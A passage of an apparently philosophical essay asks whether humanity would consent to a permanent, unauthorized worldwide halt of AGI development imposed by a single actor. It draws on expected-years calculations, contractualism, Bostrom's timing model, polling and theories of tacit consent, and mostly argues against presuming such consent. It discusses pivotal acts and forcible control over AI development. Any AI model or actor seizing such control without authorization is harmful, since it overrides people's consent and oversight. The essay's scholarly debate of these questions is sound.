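If both care only about expected years of life, the man prefers a permanent halt when *p* is above 0.5, and the woman prefers it only when *p* is above 0.92. At *p* = 0.6, building AGI gives each of them 40 expected years. Without it, he has 50 years left and she has 8, so he wants the halt and she wants AGI. Neither is wrong about the facts or the arithmetic, so more information will not resolve their disagreement.

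Adding parties widens the gap. A newborn who can expect 73 years without AGI prefers the halt when *p* is above 0.27. If future people count, and each would live 80 years in a halted world and 100 in a world where AGI went well, the halt is better for them when *p* is above 0.2, provided the halted world lasts long enough for them to be born.

The two also cannot look up *p*. A 30-year-old who puts it at 0.1 wants AGI built, and an equally well-informed one who puts it at 0.6 wants it stopped. Asking what people would choose "if they understood the danger" does not settle which 30-year-old to imagine.

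Replacing the permanent halt with a temporary pause can restore agreement. Suppose that five years of safety research would cut *p* from 0.6 to 0.2. With a five-year pause, the man expects 85 more years of life, 5 during the pause and 80 after it. He expects 50 from the permanent halt and 40 from building at once. The woman also expects 85 if she is sure to live out her eight years. If instead her chance of dying is the same every year, she may die before the pause ends, but she still expects about 47. Both prefer the pause to either of the other options. If the pause lasts ten years and reduces the risk by the same amount, she again prefers building AGI now.

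### Three ways of choosing for everyone

When people's answers differ, a theory of fair agreement might supply the decision rule. Rawls thinks that the parties to his imagined contract, behind a "veil of ignorance" that also hides their age, health and generation, would follow the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, the halt is the better option whenever *p* is above zero, because its worst outcome for anyone is living only eight more years, while the worst outcome of AGI is dying now.

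Rawls defended maximin only for cases where people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains beyond a minimum they can secure, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. AGI arguably fits, except that someone with eight years left, or eight months, may care a great deal about gains beyond that minimum. Rawls also meant his original position to select principles for a society's basic institutions, and there he compared people's life prospects. If maximin ranks prospects instead of outcomes, the worst prospect under the halt is the woman's eight years, and building AGI gives everyone a better prospect than that as long as *p* is below 0.92. At *p* = 0.6, maximin therefore favors building AGI if it ranks prospects and halting if it ranks outcomes.

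The economist John Harsanyi also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise average expected utility. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he objected that someone who followed maximin would turn down a good job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash. This is a good objection to refusing every risk of catastrophe, however small, but it doesn't settle whether to accept a 60% risk. Under Harsanyi's rule, that depends on the utilities at stake and on who is included in the average. With one young person for every old one, halting gives the higher average expected utility when *p* is above 0.71. With nine young people for every old one, the threshold falls to 0.54.

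T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), does not use the veil of ignorance. It holds that an action is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that people may object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally, and may not add their complaints together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. The number of people affected therefore does not matter in the way it does for Harsanyi. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, points out that a contractualist would save one person from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

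At *p* = 0.6, the man's complaint against building AGI is 10 expected years, and the woman's complaint against the halt is 32. Hers is larger, so on this measure she can reject the halt and he cannot reject building. Above *p* = 0.71, his complaint is larger. Adding the newborn reverses the result at *p* = 0.6, because the child's complaint against building is 33 years, just above the woman's 32.

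The rules give these results for the two adults in the example:

| Rule | The halt wins if *p* is above | Result at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.92 | Neither option has it |
| Majority, if the young outnumber the old | 0.50 | Halt |
| Maximin over outcomes | 0 | Halt |
| Maximin over prospects | 0.92 | Build |
| Highest average, equal numbers | 0.71 | Build |
| Highest average, nine young for each old | 0.54 | Halt |
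| Smallest individual complaint, in expected years | 0.71 | Build |

Scanlon's test applies to principles that everyone might adopt. This matters for an unauthorized halt because "AGI development should stop" is a different principle from "anyone who judges the risk high enough may stop it by force." The second would also permit force by actors who have poor judgement, have misread the evidence or want power. Even the 30-year-old, who prefers a halt, has good reason to reject this second principle if a safer one, such as requiring several governments to agree, would protect him nearly as well.

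### Judging a risk before or after it falls

Contractualists disagree about whether to assess people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. On the ex ante view, each person objects to the prospects a principle gives her, so she discounts a possible harm by its improbability. The complaints of 10 and 32 expected years are ex ante. On the ex post view, people object to what actually happens to them, so a harm's improbability does not weaken the complaint of the person who suffers it.

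Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends the ex ante view with a case about a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Rüger calculates that if full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child, so it is in every child's interest beforehand. But about a thousand children will probably die, and on the ex post view a dead child's complaint outweighs that of a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon first took the ex post view and later accepted Frick's.

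The ex ante view also has an unwelcome result, which Suikkanen describes. A rule that picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, since each person would probably escape selection and benefit from the research. Yet most people think it would be wrong to experiment on those few against their will.

Frick's view gives particular weight to victims who are identifiable in advance. If a third vaccine would certainly fail a thousand known children, their objections to it would have full weight. The 80-year-old and the patient with a terminal illness are in a similar position under the halt, since they already know they are unlikely to outlive it. A healthy 30-year-old who will develop cancer in ten years is in a different position because nobody knows yet that he will be a victim.

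Rüger thinks this distinction should not matter. He imagines a villain who will either kill one hostage or moderately disfigure twenty-five others. If everyone can see who would die, a contractualist must save her. If the hostages are hidden in opaque boxes, the ex ante view permits her death because each hostage has only a small chance of being the one killed, but Rüger can't see why the boxes should change the answer. Applied to the halt, his objection implies that a regime should not become more wrong each time a doctor diagnoses somebody.

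In the vaccine case, Frick assumes that the children's fates are independent, so with a million children some deaths are practically certain. Whereas if AGI goes wrong in the way advocates of the halt fear, it kills everyone, and otherwise it kills nobody. An ex post contractualist therefore can't argue that building it is bound to produce a victim. But the halt is bound to leave some people to die of diseases that AGI might have cured.

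Even the size of an ex post complaint is uncertain. If AGI kills everyone, the man loses 50 years of life. If the halt blocks an AGI that would have worked, the woman loses 92, so by years lost she has the greater complaint. But he would die at 30 and she would die at 88, so by total length of life he is much worse off.

Some positions fall between the two views. Suikkanen counts both the harms that occur and the risks people had to live under, so the 30-year-old would have some complaint against AGI developers even if nothing went wrong. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know about the risk. This is hard to apply to AGI because the objective risk is in dispute.

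### Bostrom's risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) works out the interests of people now alive in far more detail. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it at once has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 33%. The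 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, which is different from a risk that people would accept.

The more useful model asks how long to wait. The risk at launch falls each year as safety research progresses, while people go on dying of other causes. The formula for the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀ (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. In effect, people should wait as long as another year of research reduces the risk by more than the year's ordinary deaths cost them.

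With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a delay of about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about four years if it falls by half each year. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. Very fast and very slow progress therefore both favour an early launch. The exception is an extremely high risk that research barely reduces, in which case the best choice in Bostrom's model is never to launch.

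Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future tends to lengthen the delay, while expecting a better life after AGI shortens it. People who value each additional year less than the one before, as studies of health choices suggest people do, should be more cautious. In the two-person example, the degree of caution he uses would lower the man's threshold for the halt from 0.5 to about 0.4 and the woman's from 0.92 to about 0.85. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast progress to AGI and then a pause of months or a few years before full deployment.

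Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. Those who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want AGI sooner, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to favour speed. He rejects one view that would favour delay, on which years of life beyond about seventy add no value. On that view, an 80-year-old has nothing at stake and a 30-year-old has 40 valuable years left with or without AGI, so halting is better if AGI carries any risk at all. Bostrom replies that old people put a high value on staying alive. In a study he cites of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their surrogates underestimated this reluctance, which suggests that guesses about what strangers would agree to may also be wrong.

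Bostrom's paper is about what would be good for people, which does not directly settle what they would consent to. He notes that people may care about their grandchildren, value future generations or misjudge their own interests. He also says that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong, including a powerful control apparatus and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. He thinks indefinite postponement is a greater worry under a single dominant actor, who may always have a reason to wait a little longer, and this worry counts against the halt in particular.

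A critic commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, called its result a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. People ordinarily also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, but that it could be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence. In *Full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65, so he is worried about his own survival, the interest that Bostrom's model measures.

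The critics seem right that the model cannot stand in for what people would say. But it does show that existing people would also die because of a halt, which its advocates often leave out. The result depends heavily on how many years people could gain from AGI. With 1,400 years to gain instead of 100, both people in the example would want AGI at *p* = 0.6. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier suggested that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

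### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom sets aside the interests of future generations, who are difficult to include if the question is about consent. Some critics reject inheritable changes to human genes because future people have not agreed to them. Gunderson (2008) replies in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that it makes no sense to say that an unborn person consents now, so it makes no sense to object that they do not.

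He thinks guessing what future people would say does not help either. When doctors treat an unconscious patient, they know something about her values or culture, but nobody knows what values people will have several generations from now or what technologies will have shaped them. A proxy cannot report the wishes of someone who has never had any. She can only act in that person's interest, and then consent is no longer part of the justification.

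The philosopher Fritz Allhoff disagrees, arguing that people can presume future consent to anything that increases primary goods, which are things that are reasonable to want whatever else one wants, such as intelligence. Gunderson answers that someone could reject any such good. For example, a person might think that greater intelligence would provoke envy, or that a better memory would be a curse if they have things to forget.

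Allhoff's argument applies better to survival than to memory, because hardly anyone wants an early death. But the main argument for the halt is that without it future people will never be born, and people who are never born have no wishes to frustrate. People born under the halt will have wishes about how they are governed, and these are as hard to predict as Gunderson says.

Scanlon's approach offers another reply, because it compares the standpoints that different principles would create and does not need the wishes of particular individuals. People can now consider the standpoint of someone who grows up under an AI ban she cannot change, and can see that she would have a serious complaint even if they don't know her name or tastes. Moral reasoning can therefore take account of future people's reasons, but this does not amount to their consent.

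Gunderson reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Instead of appealing to future consent, he would ask whether an action leaves later people able to reflect on moral questions and act on their answers. On that test, preventing extinction counts strongly in favour of the halt, since extinction would leave no one to reflect, but a regime that nobody could ever revise would count against it. If the lack of future people's consent is no objection to building AGI, it is also no objection to stopping it, and neither side can claim that future people have consented.

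### Extrapolating what humanity wants

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) tries to specify what humanity as a whole would want, in order to give a very powerful, benevolent AI a goal. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises the idea, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would repeat the process and act on the desires that converged. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) presents this as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine, since the machine would discover the goals that people would want on reflection.

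This answers most of the five questions. The parties are humankind, their information and reasoning are greatly improved, and the decision rule is convergence. The list of options is left open because the extrapolated people would find their own. The procedure is not fixed either. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that extrapolated humankind might choose to change the procedure or to write something other than an AI. In principle, extrapolated humankind could choose a worldwide halt.

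The standard objection is that human values may not converge. An older version of the LessWrong page lists this as one of two main problems, along with the program being extremely hard to write. The page also reports that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, because he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a good place to live.

At *p* = 0.6 the two adults agree on every fact and still want different things because they have different amounts to lose, so convergence can fail even without ignorance or bad reasoning. Defenders can reply that if the two grew up further together, the old woman might care more about the young man's future, and he might care more about her remaining years. Wiser people might also find an option that suits them both, like the five-year pause. These are reasonable hopes, but there is no evidence that eight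 billion people would come to agree, and knowledge might strengthen a person's convictions as easily as weaken them.

The idea also needs a rule for questions on which extrapolations diverge. If the AI does nothing in those cases, AI laboratories remain free to continue, which is the outcome one side prefers. A more basic difficulty for the halt is that carrying out the extrapolation would need an AI far more capable and trustworthy than any that exists, which is the kind of system the halt is supposed to prevent. An actor who stops AGI now can only guess at the extrapolation's result.

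### Which specifications give a definite answer

Some combinations produce an answer. Maximin over outcomes favours the halt at any level of risk, but only because it treats a 1% chance of extinction like a 99% chance. Average expected years gives a definite result once someone specifies *p*, the benefits of AGI and the ages of the people who count. Scanlon's ex ante version does too, though adding one baby to the population can reverse it. Each answer is only as secure as its inputs, and reasonable people dispute all of them.

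Agreement that holds when the rule changes is rarer. It appears when the risk is so high, above 92% in the example, that even people close to death would do better without AGI. It also appears for a short pause that greatly reduces the risk. The pause is the more interesting case because it does not depend on believing that doom is nearly certain. But unlike the halt, a pause ends, and people of very different ages could accept its terms.

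Permanent, unauthorized rule by one actor is the hardest option to justify by hypothetical agreement, however that agreement is specified. If a treaty or a pause would provide about the same protection, even people who fear AGI would have little reason to choose rule by an actor they cannot replace. Humanity would then refuse under the most natural specification, which keeps people's actual values and gives them the evidence. If the only alternative is near-certain extinction, humanity would agree to the act that stops AGI under almost every specification, but that agreement would not extend to the terms of any particular regime.

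An advocate therefore needs people to believe both that extinction is close to certain and that nothing short of the halt would prevent it. Some may already believe this, and living adults can say whether they agree to the halt, so nobody has to imagine their answers.

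## What do surveys and public deliberation show about whether people would agree?

Since 2025 pollsters have asked thousands of people, mostly in the United States, whether development of advanced AI should slow down, pause or stop. Large majorities of Americans want slower development, and in several polls about two-thirds supported a pause. But support for a pause depends heavily on which alternative the pollster offers, and the questions don't mention that one actor would impose the halt without authorization, which is what makes it controversial.

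### Most Americans want AI to slow down

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

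Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want stricter testing, a short delay or a permanent ban. Most seem to want something short of a ban. A September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose careful development, but they were divided over who should regulate it (Balara, 2025).

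Many people also seem to hold these opinions lightly. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that, in a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A voter who expects extinction but ranks two other issues higher may not have thought much about her answer, or she may think politics can't help. Either way, it would be rash to infer that she would accept the sacrifices a worldwide halt would require.

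### How the alternative changes the answer

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 US adults. It asked about a proposal from "some experts" to pause work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. The pause was supported by 67% of respondents and opposed by 16%, while 17% were unsure. The question gave a reason to support the pause without mentioning any reason to oppose it.

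The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, commissioned a more detailed survey of 2,000 US adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a definition of superhuman AI and a sentence saying that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In another question, 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

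However, respondents rated each policy separately, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Their answers show that they could accept either policy, but not which they would choose.

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In two questions, one option was a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research shows that it would be safe. When the only alternative was no regulation of AI developers, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% of the same respondents chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the first result as more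 a rejection of having no rules than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. At least 48% must have both agreed with this and preferred standards to a ban. The two answers can be consistent, since someone may expect good standards to ensure control before such systems exist. But people also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when offered no alternative. An advocate of the halt who quoted only the 82% figure would mislead readers about what these voters want.

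Two polls from September 2026 differ almost as much. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, and that even among Republicans 63% were in favour. Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 US adults whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or continue it for the benefits. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know.

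| Pollster or sponsor | Respondents | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | For or against a temporary pause until stronger regulation | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Support for an immediate pause until AI is provably safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
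| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | For or against a bill with a pause and a superintelligence ban | 68% for, 25% against |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause to reduce risk, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |

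The surveys differ in sample and date, so wording can't explain every gap in the table, though it does explain the gap within the AI Policy Institute's survey. Claims about hypothetical agreement are also indefinite until someone specifies the alternative.

### People outside the United States

Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, surveying more than 2,000 people in each country. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue. The Romanian news site Digi24, in *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, reports that majorities in several of the countries would accept falling behind others in AI if that made its development safer. Trump voters in the United States were less willing, with nearly half saying the country should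 not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks, according to the Ukrainian site IRTAFAX, in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

All six countries are rich Western democracies, with about a tenth of the world's population between them. They do not include India, Indonesia, Nigeria or China, and no halt could work without stopping Chinese laboratories. People elsewhere may see AI differently. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Someone can feel positive about AI and still want superintelligence banned, so the poll does not measure opposition to a pause, but it is a good reason not to assume that people everywhere share Western worries about AI.

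### Old and young, informed and uninformed

In two surveys, older people were more cautious about AI than younger people, even though an 80-year-old who cared only about expected years of life would have much more reason than a 30-year-old to want AGI built. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Its question was about AI in general, but the Future of Life Institute's survey suggests a similar pattern for superhuman AI. Of the 16% who wanted its development to proceed at a normal commercial pace or faster, 39% were under 35. In the Fox News poll, however, Balara reported that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to support a slower pace.

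Where older respondents are more cautious, they may doubt that AI will give them another century of life, or care more about their grandchildren than about living longer. Whatever the reason, an actor who inferred consent from life expectancy could wrongly conclude that the old are more willing to consent than the young.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what people would say if they knew more about a subject. Organisers question a random sample of the public, then question them again after they have read balanced briefing papers, discussed the subject in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree. A citizens' assembly is similar but usually ends with recommendations. Either would be better evidence about hypothetical consent than an ordinary poll, because the participants keep their own values and answer for themselves after learning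 the facts.

None of the surveys above used this method. The closest is a comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) between people who know more and less about AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how accurately they judged what AI can already do. In the highest-scoring group, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% in the lowest-scoring group.

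This may not mean that learning more about AI would lead people to favour a halt, because the test included whether AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who had heard alarming news about AI were likely to score higher. Other kinds of familiarity with AI went with the opposite view. Among respondents who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge. Their jobs may bias them, or they may know something the others do not. A survey that questions each person once cannot show how their views would change.

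### Who should act, and how

The surveys cover means less than ends. The AI Policy Institute gave voters arguments for and against the United States working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 55% supported the idea while 26% opposed it (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Support for the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, is support for a national law.

The Future of Life Institute asked survey respondents who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI. They most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The technology companies building it came fourth, although people who knew least about AI put them first. This is a problem for an AI company that might carry out the halt, since the public prefers several other bodies to make such decisions.

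None of these questions mentions sabotage, force or a single actor who stops AI development everywhere without authorization. The most popular proposal in the June survey, supported by 86%, was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, but it did not specify who would control the switch. Supporters might have imagined an engineer at the company, a federal agency or the president.

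### Signatures and a draft treaty

Tens of thousands of people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

Signing is a deliberate public act, so it is better evidence of a person's will than a survey answer. But signatories choose themselves and are a tiny part of humanity. They also asked for public buy-in as a condition for lifting the prohibition, not for imposing it. A supporter of the halt could conclude that public agreement is needed only to build AI, not to stop it. That puts the burden of proof on developers, which is reasonable for a temporary ban by governments that answer to voters. It is much less reasonable for a ban enforced by a single unelected actor,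 because the public then has no say in the ban or in how the enforcer uses its power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, describes what such a prohibition could look like. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would monitor training above 10²². Any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, and the restrictions might last for decades.

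The draft's terms are stricter than the ones pollsters have described. The AI Policy Institute asked about AI more powerful than today's, but the draft sets its limit below the computing used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Supporting a temporary pause also does not imply accepting inspections and research bans for a generation.

The proposal relies on the consent of governments, but it does not rely on all of them equally. The United States and China would be the initial members of its executive council, and the coalition could use economic sanctions to bring in reluctant countries. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, which they think is smaller than the risk on the current path. Although they are among the people most eager for a worldwide halt, they say that the political will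 to adopt the agreement does not yet exist, and they do not claim that the world's governments currently agree to a halt.

### Governments that have said no

The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, and Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. He has also resisted recent calls for greater government oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some employees of AI companies support the Sanders–Casar bill, but the same article says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

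The European Union has been more sympathetic. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed the calls for caution in September 2026 and invited the leading laboratories to talks about their pace. Such talks are a much weaker step than letting someone else shut the laboratories down.

A doctor who finds a signed card refusing transfusions in an unconscious patient's wallet can no longer presume consent, whatever most patients would want. Similarly, an elected government's refusal to slow AI development doesn't settle whether a halt is justified, but anyone who imposed one anyway could not presume consent as if no one had refused.

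Trump may not speak for Americans on this subject. Most of them think AI is moving too fast, and 67% disapprove of how he is handling it, according to Ortutay and Sanders. This weakens his refusal as evidence of what Americans want, but it does not give anyone else his authority. If most of a company's shareholders dislike a board decision, they can vote the directors out, but their discontent does not entitle a stranger to sign contracts for the company. American voters can likewise elect a Congress that will pass the bill.

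### Agreement to the goal and agreement to the halt

If humanity's consent means everyone's consent, the polls show that humanity does not currently agree. In the Politico survey, 31% of US adults wanted AI development to continue, which would be roughly 80 million people. Some of them might change their minds if they learned more.

If majority support counts as agreement, there is a good case that Americans want governments to slow advanced AI and keep it under control. There is a fair case that about half the people in several other Western countries would accept a pause. Most people live in countries with no comparable evidence. Even in the United States, support for a ban falls sharply when people can choose mandatory standards instead.

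Support for the halt itself is unknown, but the evidence gives some reason to expect it to be lower than support for a pause. Respondents who back a pause usually have in mind something temporary, and they would rather leave decisions to scientific bodies and regulators than to companies. People who are frightened enough might still approve of a lone actor, particularly if they had given up on governments. Their answers about pauses are not enough to tell, because a person can want an outcome and still object to someone imposing it by destructive means.

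Pollsters could describe a scenario in which one company or country has disabled advanced AI everywhere without permission and will enforce the ban for decades, give a treaty or national standards as the alternative, and ask people whether they agree with what was done. They could ask separately about disabling AI and about the regime that enforces the ban, and repeat the questions after a deliberative exercise.

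## When does silence count as consent?

Pollsters have asked a few thousand people about advanced AI, and most other people have said nothing about it. After a halt, most people would probably stay silent, go to work, use whatever machines still ran and obey any new rules that applied to them. An actor who wanted to claim their consent could argue that they knew about the halt and could have objected but didn't.

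People sometimes agree by keeping quiet. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about when this happens, and international lawyers have had to decide it in disputes over land.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

John Locke held that nobody comes under a government's authority without his own consent. Few people ever swear allegiance to a government, so he had to find their consent in something else they do. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), section 119, he wrote that anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws. This includes people who own land, rent a room for a week, or are "barely travelling freely on the highway", and in effect anyone who is in the country.

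By this standard nearly everyone would have consented to the regime within a day. But Locke held that the duty created by tacit consent lasts only while a person uses the government's territory, so a landowner who sells his land may leave and join another commonwealth, or start one in an empty part of the world. He thought that only an express promise binds someone for good, and that a father's agreement cannot bind his son. People cannot leave a worldwide regime, and it is meant to bind those born after it began.

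David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that people can consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice. A poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is not free to emigrate. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not accept the captain's rule by staying on board, since he would drown if he left. Hume thought the truest tacit consent of this kind was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

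People living under the halt would be like the man carried aboard a ship while asleep, except that they would have no hope of getting off. AI developers did not ask for their consent either, but that doesn't mean people agree to the halt by living under it.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by reading tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has really consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. Courts use rebuttable presumptions in many everyday matters, and on this reading a person who lived quietly under the regime would count as consenting until she showed otherwise. This is more plausible than treating a walk down the road as a promise. But the presumption is reasonable only if most people who disagree would show it, which depends on how safe and useful it is for them to do so.

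### Simmons's boardroom

The philosopher A. John Simmons, the most influential modern critic of Locke on this point, published his account of consent in a 1976 paper and expanded it in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). On his account, to consent is to give someone else a special right to act where normally only you may act, and to take on a duty not to interfere. You can consent without saying anything, but only if you do so knowingly and voluntarily.

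In Simmons's example, the chairman of a company's board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday and that attendance is mandatory. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The directors have agreed, and they must attend just as if they had said "aye". Simmons sets out five conditions for such silence to be a sign of consent, and the halt has difficulty meeting each of them.

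Silence counts as consent only if the situation clearly calls for consent and the person knows it. Writers on AI have discussed pivotal acts in public for about a decade with little protest from governments, but someone who reads an essay and doesn't object doesn't know that anyone is asking for her permission. After the halt, the actor could announce to the world that it was waiting for objections. Many people would hear this, though roughly two billion do not use the internet, and others would not realise that their silence would count as consent.

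People must also have a definite and reasonably long period in which to object, and must know how to do so. The actor could allow ninety days and publish an address for objections. If it did so only after the act, silence could count, at best, as consent to the regime from the end of the ninety days. Whether it could also count as consent to the act itself is a question about retrospective consent.

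The deadline for objections must also be obvious. At the board meeting, it comes when the chairman moves on. But a regime may last thirty years, and a girl who was ten at the deadline never had a chance to object. A regime that sets only one deadline cannot claim the consent of anyone who grows up after it, though it could reopen the question every few years.

Simmons's fourth condition is that objecting must be reasonably easy. A board whose members could dissent only by doing a perfect back handspring would fail it. Governments could easily object by sending a diplomatic note. Individuals might sign a statement, or vote if someone organised a vote. But many of them live under governments that punish dissent on any subject, so for them the condition could fail through no fault of the actor.

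Lastly, silence counts as consent only if dissent would not be extremely harmful to the dissenter. If the chairman is also the local magistrate and jails anyone who objects, the directors' silence is not evidence of consent. If they merely fear that he won't give them a lift to the station, their silence still counts. A laboratory that objects to the halt by switching its machines back on can expect another attack, so its staying idle is no sign of consent. A laboratory that objects only in writing might suffer nothing. But its silence would count only if its staff believed this beforehand, and an actor that has just disabled equipment all over the world without warning gives them little reason to.

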